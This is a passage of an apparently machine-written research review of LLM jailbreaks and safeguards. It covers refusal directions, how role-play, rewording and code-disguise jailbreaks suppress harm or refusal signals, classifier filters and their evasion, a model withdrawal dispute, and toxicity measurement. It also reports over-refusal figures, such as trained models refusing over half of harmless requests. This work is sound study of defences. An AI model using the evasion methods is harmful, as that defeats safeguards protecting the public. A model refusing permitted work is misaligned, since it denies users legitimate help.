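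The training helped less against attacks that search for an effective prompt. These attacks' success rate fell from 37 to 18 per cent on one set of requests and from 66 to 19 per cent on another. The protection also weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the method using 50-token openings, their model failed 4 per cent of the time on 25-token openings and 21 per cent of the time on 100-token openings.

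At each step, adversarial training looks for the case the current model handles worst and trains the model on it. Lyu and colleagues use partly written answers that the model is especially likely to continue in a harmful way, and train it to return to a refusal. This reduced the success rate of a prompt-searching attack on Llama 2 7B from 34.5 to 2.5 per cent. The success rate of attacks in which another language model rewrites the request fell from 5.5–7.5 per cent to 1 per cent. But on long harmful openings, the adversarially trained model did no better than the one trained by Qi's simpler method, and with Gemma 2 9B it did worse at every length tested. The researchers present their method as a first attempt.

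Other methods strengthen the effect of safety training throughout the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and compared them with versions trained with ordinary DPO. Staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as much over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as much between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded. Bach and colleagues penalised the tokens that the base model still favoured, and report that this cut attack success by 48 to 98 per cent across Llama and Qwen models.

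Shallow alignment therefore looks more like a result of how developers have usually trained models than a permanent feature. But nearly all these experiments used open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, some of them several years old. Developers of the largest models rarely publish enough about their safety training for outsiders to tell whether it is equally shallow or already includes similar remedies.

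### Refusal inside the model

Researchers can also look for refusal in a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each token. For each token, the numbers at a given layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space often corresponds to a recognisable feature, such as the text's language or whether its tone is positive.

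Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. They computed it by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Erasing this direction from the activations made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model replied that the information could be dangerous when asked for three benefits of yoga. The result held in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models, as much of the evidence in this area is.

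Refusal depends so heavily on a single direction in the model's activations that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove it. This dependence also helps explain some jailbreaks that use only a prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that adding certain strings of characters to a harmful request weakens the refusal signal before the model begins its answer.

The single direction is a simplification, though. After the researchers removed it, three Llama 2 models with their usual system prompt still answered only 4 to 23 per cent of harmful requests, so something else was helping them refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can each control refusal, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026). In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, unclear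 requests and tasks the model can't do, in three models with seven to nine billion weights. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model phrased its refusal.

#### Recognising harm without refusing it

A model may represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction led it to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing whether it judged the instructions harmful.

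*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to compare three kinds of successful jailbreak on models with seven or eight billion weights. A role-play attack suppressed refusal but left the harm signal in place. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal instead, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. An earlier paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), also found that many jailbreaks weaken the harm signal. But one that worked on a Qwen model 97 per cent of the time seemed to weaken it less than others did, so weakening the harm signal can't be the only way a jailbreak works.

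The harm signal can also return while the model is writing. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, it returned strongly for the role-play and rewording attacks and partly for the code attack, but by then the model was already committed to answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that harm becomes easier to detect in the activations as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal was much clearer when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, with little of it in the ordinary words of the answer.

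Chua and colleagues' remedy is to train the two signals to appear together. If a measures how far the activations point in the harmfulness direction and b does the same for refusal, the training penalty for a harmful prompt is:

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

The penalty is zero only when both a and b reach the target m. For example, if m is 0.5, a model with a at 0.6 and b at 0.1 recognises the harm but barely moves towards refusing, and gets a penalty of 0.4. For harmless prompts, the penalty pushes both signals down. The researchers applied the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch harm that the model missed in the prompt. Average attack success across four kinds of jailbreak fell to a little over a fifth of its previous level in both main models, and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) did not increase.

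#### Signs of competing objectives

Some evidence from inside models also supports the first of Wei and colleagues' causes, competing objectives. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They examined attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the text, and identified a few that supported refusal and a few that supported continuing. In Llama 2 7B, the jailbreak normally worked on 16 per cent of requests in one test set. Strengthening three of the continuation heads raised this to 64 per cent, while strengthening three of the refusal heads lowered it to 4 per cent. This is close to observing the two objectives compete directly, but it comes from one type of jailbreak and two models with seven billion weights each.

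Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a more abstract account. They treat a prompt as a point that can move continuously, and ask which small movements would shift the model from refusing towards answering. Call the most effective movement g. It has two parts:

g = u + r

The first part, u, also changes how harmful the model takes the request to be, while the second part, r, doesn't. In an ideally trained model, r would be zero, because only a change in harmfulness could affect whether the model refuses. If r isn't zero, the model can move towards answering while the request keeps its harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues call these movements refusal-escape directions.

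They prove that r is the sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some of these contributions vanish only under special mathematical conditions. To eliminate r, the more flexible parts of the network would have to cancel those contributions while still supporting good answers to harmless requests, so safety and usefulness can conflict.

However, this trade-off depends on assumptions about how a model represents harm, and it doesn't show how much usefulness a safer model would lose. Prompts also consist of separate words, so they can't be varied continuously. Even if an escape direction exists, there may be no actual sentence along it.

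### Does it help to reason first?

If the opening of an answer matters so much, a developer could have the model decide there whether to help. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained two models with eight billion weights to do this. At each turn of a conversation, the model assesses what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, writes down a decision to comply or refuse, and then writes its reply. Training rewarded the model when its decision in the last turn was right for that conversation.

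The researchers tested the models on five sets of attacks that build up over several turns. They also measured over-refusal on XSTest and XSB, which contain harmless requests that models may mistake for harmful ones.

| Model | Version | Safe replies to attacks | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | told to assess first | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
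| Llama 3.1 8B | trained to assess first | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | told to assess first | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | trained to assess first | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Both models became much safer, and their scores on general tests of ability hardly changed. But they refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which seems to understate it. Some of the improvement in safety may come from the models refusing more readily rather than judging requests better. The trained models were weakest on MHJ, a set of multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, where only 59 per cent of the Llama model's replies and 75 per cent of the Qwen model's were safe.

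Training Llama to assess the request made a much bigger difference than telling it to do so. This suggests that extra text before the answer isn't enough, and that the model has to learn to use it. The results from larger models are encouraging but limited. More reasoning went with more resistance in Cisco's test of Grok 4.1 Fast and on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but comparisons between different companies' models showed no dependable link between ability and security.

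Reasoning may even help attackers. Galisai and colleagues cite research in which structured analytical tasks increased attack success, apparently because the model focused on completing the task. Reasoning about the user's intentions probably makes a model more likely to detect an attack than reasoning about how to solve the problem it was given.

### Missing values or imperfect robustness?

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that jailbreaks are evidence that a model has learned a different goal from the one its training was supposed to teach, which is called inner misalignment. The post considers only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. No developer rewards a model for answering these, companies have strong reasons to prevent it, and models seem able to tell that the requests are wrong. The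 post argues that if a model still answers when the request is in another language or format, it has learned some narrow substitute for the rule against helping people cause serious harm.

Several replies to the post disagree. One is that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect, which leaves open how good it needs to be. Another is that someone with good values can be deceived. Many jailbreaks invent circumstances in which helping would be right, and a model that believes the story is gullible rather than bad. This fits much of the criminal use that Talos found, in which attackers claimed to have permission. A third is that a language model can play many characters, and a jailbreak may replace the usual assistant with one that has worse values. The post's author answers that what matters is whether the whole system is safe, which is surely right for anyone deciding whether to release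 it.

The internal evidence supports different explanations for different attacks. When rewording suppresses the harm signal, the model seems to mistake the request for a harmless one. That explanation fits role-play less well, because the harm signal remains and the model answers anyway. Still, a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones shows only that the model can distinguish them, not that it has a value and is acting against it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models also sometimes refuse requests they internally represent as harmless.

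The post is right that models have learned a narrower rule than developers intended. If their refusals depended on harm itself, a change of literary style would have weakened them much less in most of the 31 models. But calling this inner misalignment suggests that the model is pursuing some other goal, and these experiments provide little evidence of one. They suggest a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing to help with it. Chua and colleagues removed most of the successful jailbreaks in two small models by strengthening that connection, without teaching the models new values.

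## What do filters around the model add, and what do they cost?

Filters around the model can block a harmful request before the model answers it, or cut off a harmful answer while the model is writing it. The best filters have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find. But they also block some harmless requests, and every check uses computing power.

### What the filters check

An input filter screens the user's message, and an output filter screens the model's answer. If a pupil scatters a question to the homework tutor across a long document, no single part looks like a request for the answer, so the input filter can miss it. If the tutor then replies in a private code, the reply looks harmless to an output filter that checks it alone. A whole-exchange filter checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes such a code easier to detect.

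Most of these filters are language models, usually smaller than the one they guard, trained to produce a harm score. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

A probe is a filter that needs much less compute. It calculates a harm score from the activations that the guarded model already produces, so no second model has to process the text. A simple probe measures how far those activations point in a direction that separates harmful text from harmless text.

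### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are the best documented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the list allowed explanations of school chemistry and blocked help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated, reworded and disguised these examples, then trained an input filter and an output filter on them. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

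After each token the model writes, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate is too high. Users therefore don't have to wait for the filter to check a finished answer, although they may see the beginning of one that it later stops.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic explained the system's design to the participants, and for most of the programme it told them which answers had counted and let them try again. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. They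 submitted 113 reports, none of which showed a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. One appeared to, because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers then built a more practical version covering only chemical weapons. In an automated test with jailbreaks held back from its training, this version reduced attack success from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. However, the system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was the prototype, not this version.

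Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. With safety training alone, the attacks succeeded about 14 per cent of the time. An input filter reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The starting figure is low because many participants had softened their questions to get them past the filters, and the answers often contained little harmful information.

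The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 0.6 chance of getting a full answer at each step, and a project has ten steps, the chance of getting full answers to all of them is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

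This is about 1 in 165. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry a step or find the missing information elsewhere, so it probably overstates the protection. But it shows why a filter can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

### A cheaper second version

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that attackers could get past the original design by splitting up a request or disguising the answer. These disguises also make the model less capable: Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one such attack and 32 per cent under another. An attacker may therefore get past the filter but receive a wrong answer. However, the large gap between the two lower scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

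The researchers first replaced the two filters with one that checks the whole exchange, which was harder to evade but cost 50 per cent more to run. They then used a two-stage cascade, in which a small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter. The small filter doesn't refuse anything, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the final version, a probe replaced the small filter.

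If a is the list of activations at one token, the probe calculates:

z = w · a + b

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The numbers w and b come from training, and the second line turns the score z into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with four billion weights.

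Training the probe is harder than running it. It has to judge an answer that the model is still writing, but the training data has only one label for each whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and one of them later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, since half of the answers that begin this way have the label "harmful". The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm, and they gave each position t in the text a weight:

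weightₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The weights are again a softmax, here over the averaged scores zₜ. If three positions have scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99 per cent of the weight. Training therefore concentrates on the part of the answer that looks harmful, and barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless.

In the final version, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger filter, and the system gives their scores almost equal weight. This works well because a probe and a separate filter tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary filters agree more often, so adding the second helps less.

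| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Whole-exchange filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no jailbreak drew answers of that quality to all eight questions. The researchers also ran the system on a month of real traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests.

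The reduction in compute is impressive, but the headline figure of 40 times compares the final system with the whole-exchange filter, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction from the first version is about 29 times. The paper also contrasts the 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent reported by Sharma and colleagues. But the first version refused only 0.073 per cent in the new tests, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

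The evidence for greater security is weaker than the table might suggest, because the counts are small. If the final system had been no more secure than the first, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

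### Why most alarms are false

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent sounds negligible, but harmful requests may be much rarer than that. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter detects 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones. If H is the number of harmful requests, B the number of harmless ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged requests that are really harmful is:

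d × H / (d × H + f × B)

The filter catches 99 harmful requests and flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2 per cent of the requests it flags are harmful. Perfect detection would catch only one more harmful request. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the harmful share of flagged requests to about 3.8 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38 per cent, the filter would flag 38,000 harmless requests, and only about one flagged request in 385 would be harmful.

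A flag is therefore poor evidence that a particular user means harm. A company that banned everyone its filter flagged would mostly ban innocent customers, so it makes sense to respond mildly, for example by passing the request to a less capable model. Repeated flags from one account are better evidence, though a chemist with legitimate questions may trigger them too.

False alarms aren't spread evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate filters did. An average of 0.05 per cent could mean that most people never trigger the filter while some researchers trigger it every week. Newer evaluations measure over-refusal too. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on both refusing harmful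 requests and answering harmless ones.

The 1 per cent of harmful requests that the filter misses also matter more than they seem to, because an attacker can keep trying. Companies therefore also monitor accounts, because repeated blocked requests should attract attention before one succeeds.

### Attackers who adapt

Published detection rates are often too high because researchers measured them with a fixed list of old attacks. The defence may have been trained on similar attacks, and the attacks were designed to beat other systems. A real attacker can study the defence, see what it blocks and try something else. Adaptive testing imitates this by using attacks designed against the specific defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences,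 although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Anthropic's bounty programmes were adaptive, because participants knew how the system worked and could change their approach. The automated test in which attack success fell from 86 to under 5 per cent was not adaptive, although it included new kinds of jailbreak. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used an automated technique called *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* to show that even the best commercial filters can fail against a determined enough attacker.

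Jailbreaks can also look more effective than they are if researchers test them on a model without its filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested the whole sequence of input filter, model and output filter, and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique they tried. They used ten attack methods, seven models and six filters, with 417 harmful prompts and a harmless prompt on the same topic for each. For example, they might pair a request to glorify an atrocity with a request to write about its history.

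The filters differed widely in how many harmful prompts they caught and how many harmless ones they flagged. Prompt Guard, a small filter from Meta, detected every harmful prompt when there was no jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless one. Xin and colleagues list it among the most effective filters against jailbreaks, but its results are not evidence that jailbreaks are easy to detect, because it flagged harmless prompts too. The results for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter, are more convincing. o3 let through no more than 4 per cent of the prompts in any attack on GPT-4o and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard, a specialised filter, wrongly flagged only 6 per cent and was about 250 times faster, but it let through 48 per cent of the prompts in one attack on GPT-4o.

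These false-alarm rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05 per cent, because the harmless prompts were deliberately close to harmful ones and most real traffic is not. The models were also old, and the attackers had generally not designed their methods to beat these filters. So the study shows good filters stop many published jailbreaks, which fits the finding in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that two leading models withstood combinations of known techniques. It doesn't show how the filters would perform against someone trying to beat them.

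Filters are most useful against people who copy a jailbreak from the internet. Experts can still get through, but they need more time, and the answers they get may be worse.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one of the most capable public models went offline for more than two weeks because of a dispute over a jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, so its safeguards had to block the most dangerous of those abilities.

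#### The safety margin

Much computer security work is dual use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Benign requests include debugging and secure coding. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and high-risk dual use includes writing code to exploit a flaw. Prohibited requests include building ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

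Fable 5's filters are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because a filter that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss too many borderline cases. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A filter's safety margin, the extra material it blocks as a precaution, affects how much a jailbreak matters. A minor jailbreak gets the user an answer that the filter would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. With a wide margin, an attack can get past the filter without obtaining anything dangerous, but harmless users get more refusals.

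#### The order and the objection

Two groups soon reported ways past the safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked on tasks with several steps. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

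According to the presidential adviser David Sacks, the White House asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. This concern was reasonable, because if someone had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, anyone who learned of it could have used abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. But the government gave the public little basis for judging its decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the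 Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said a demonstration it reviewed had identified a few minor, known flaws. It argued that withdrawing a model for this reason would, if applied generally, stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules, based on technical facts.

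Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed with Anthropic about the Amazon findings. After reading the paper, she wrote, "It's not a jailbreak." In her view, the prompts drew out abilities that defenders need, as Ma (2026) reports in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. Anthropic had given her the paper, but she works for neither side.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If these tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of almost nothing, and the Amazon report alone was a poor reason for the order. The UK result is harder to dismiss, though it isn't clear whether it influenced the government. Davies described malicious answers and actions, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's classification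 of every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

#### The new filter

Anthropic trained another filter to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and blocked requests go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

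This shows an advantage of filters, since Anthropic fixed the problem in about two weeks with a new filter around the model. But the 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the filter will handle new ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so it inconveniences ordinary programmers to protect against a technique that, by the company's own account, gave attackers nothing new.

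### How serious is a jailbreak?

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had developed with partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the total of four scores:

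- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth measures how many different tasks or targets it works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

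A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak would take a long time to fix or would become more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. By this rule, the Amazon technique would probably also be CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

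Measuring a jailbreak against what attackers can already do is sensible, because that determines how much harm it adds. But if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak becomes less serious by this measure for every other company, even though nobody's safeguards have improved. The discoverability score can be zero for a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, so someone who reports a jailbreak responsibly may get a lower rating, and perhaps a slower response, than someone who posts it online.

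Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies listen when outside researchers report problems but dispute how serious the problems are, set their own deadlines for fixing them and don't guarantee to act. A common scale would make these disputes easier to follow, but it won't settle them if the company being criticised assigns the score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, the security industry's standard scoring system for software flaws, in use for about two decades.

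The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since taken up the idea. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), has testified that it already runs a system for sharing information among developers. The forum's rating system for jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, is still a proposal. It is modelled on CVSS and would grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use.

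## How much toxic text do models produce, and how is it measured?

A jailbreak usually takes some effort, but a model can write toxic text even when nobody wants it to. Current chatbots seldom do so in ordinary use, though the risk rises when a model plays a character, is given abusive text or has a long conversation with a hostile user. Most estimates of toxicity come from automatic classifiers, and the one researchers have used most makes systematic mistakes.

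### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. They scored the text with Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and treated 0.5 as the threshold for toxic text. Abuse is fairly rare online, so they deliberately included many toxic sentences, but about 77,000 of the prompts were still non-toxic.

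RealToxicityPrompts tested five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt. After a toxic prompt, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic ranged from 82 to 90 per cent, depending on the model. After a non-toxic prompt, it was still between 44 and 60 per cent. Some non-toxic prompts led to toxic continuations because of where they stopped, for example just after an opening quotation mark or partway through a phrase that often ends in a swear word.

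Gehman and colleagues used two measures that later papers adopted. If a model writes K continuations of a prompt, with scores t₁ to t_K, then:

expected maximum toxicity = average over all prompts of max(t₁, …, t_K)

toxicity probability = share of prompts for which max(t₁, …, t_K) ≥ 0.5

Suppose a model writes four continuations of each of two prompts. The continuations of the first prompt score 0.05, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.62, and those of the second score 0.04, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.07. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, 0.62 and 0.20, which is 0.41. One of the two prompts led to a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 50 per cent. But only one continuation in eight was toxic, and the average score was about 0.16.

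Both measures describe a model's worst output over several tries, and both rise with the number of tries, so they can make toxic text sound more common than it is. In a replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that only 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's individual outputs scored above 0.5. In the original test, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48 per cent on non-toxic prompts. These results are compatible. If each output independently had a 4.2 per cent chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 would be 66 per cent. The observed figure is probably lower because toxic outputs cluster on certain prompts, though this comparison between separate experiments is rough.

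### Toxic text in real conversations

Few people now use base models to finish sentences, so conversations with chatbots are a better guide to current rates of toxic text. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. They checked the chatbots' replies with two classifiers, the open-source Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service.

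| Chatbot | Replies flagged by Detoxify | Replies flagged by OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| All | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Claude has the highest rate by one classifier and a middling rate by the other. The sample included only 946 Claude conversations, so Claude's figures are less certain. The overall rates probably overstate abuse, because the researchers flagged anything that scored above 0.1 on Detoxify, a low threshold, and OpenAI's classifier also flags content such as violence and self-harm. People choose which conversations to share, and it isn't clear whether they favour the offensive ones.

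### What makes toxic text more likely

Yan and colleagues found that chatbots wrote more toxic replies in conversations where the users were more toxic. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66 on every platform, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This doesn't prove that toxic messages cause toxic replies, because a request for a violent story could raise the toxicity scores of both the user and the chatbot.

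Experiments that control the prompt give clearer evidence. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave toxic and non-toxic prompts to seven open-weight models. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, expected maximum toxicity was 0.35 on non-toxic prompts and 0.84 on toxic ones. For the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions, it was 0.22 and 0.56. The later training helped, but the model still tended to match the tone of its prompt. (The paper also gives a "toxicity probability" that it describes as an average score. Some of those values exceed the expected maximum, which an average can't do, so they are hard to interpret.)

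Models can also produce toxic text when a prompt concerns a minority group. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a stress test of four small instruction-trained models, using prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about such groups. Between 34 and 40 per cent of the replies were toxic.

#### Personas

A developer can assign a chatbot a persona in its system prompt. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested 90 personas on the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023 and collected more than 500,000 outputs. In the main test, they asked for remarks, usually negative, about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. They generated five answers to each request and kept the highest toxicity score.

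With no persona, the average toxicity score was 0.11, and the model answered only 13 per cent of requests for toxic remarks. With a system prompt to speak like "a bad person", the average rose to 0.62 and the model answered 96 per cent. A prompt to speak like a good person lowered the average to 0.06. The bad-person persona also raised the score from 0.09 to 0.42 when the researchers asked the model only to continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, so requests for insults don't explain the whole effect.

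The effect has also appeared in newer models. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, collected 1.4 million outputs from Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan. They combined personas with 240 social groups and six wordings of the request, from neutral to openly hostile. Some pairings of a persona with a group made the output more than 40 times as toxic as the model's default. These are extremes among about 20,000 pairings tested on each model, and a large multiple can start from a very small number, as when a score rises from 0.01 to 0.4. The size of the effect differed greatly between the four models, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

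#### Languages

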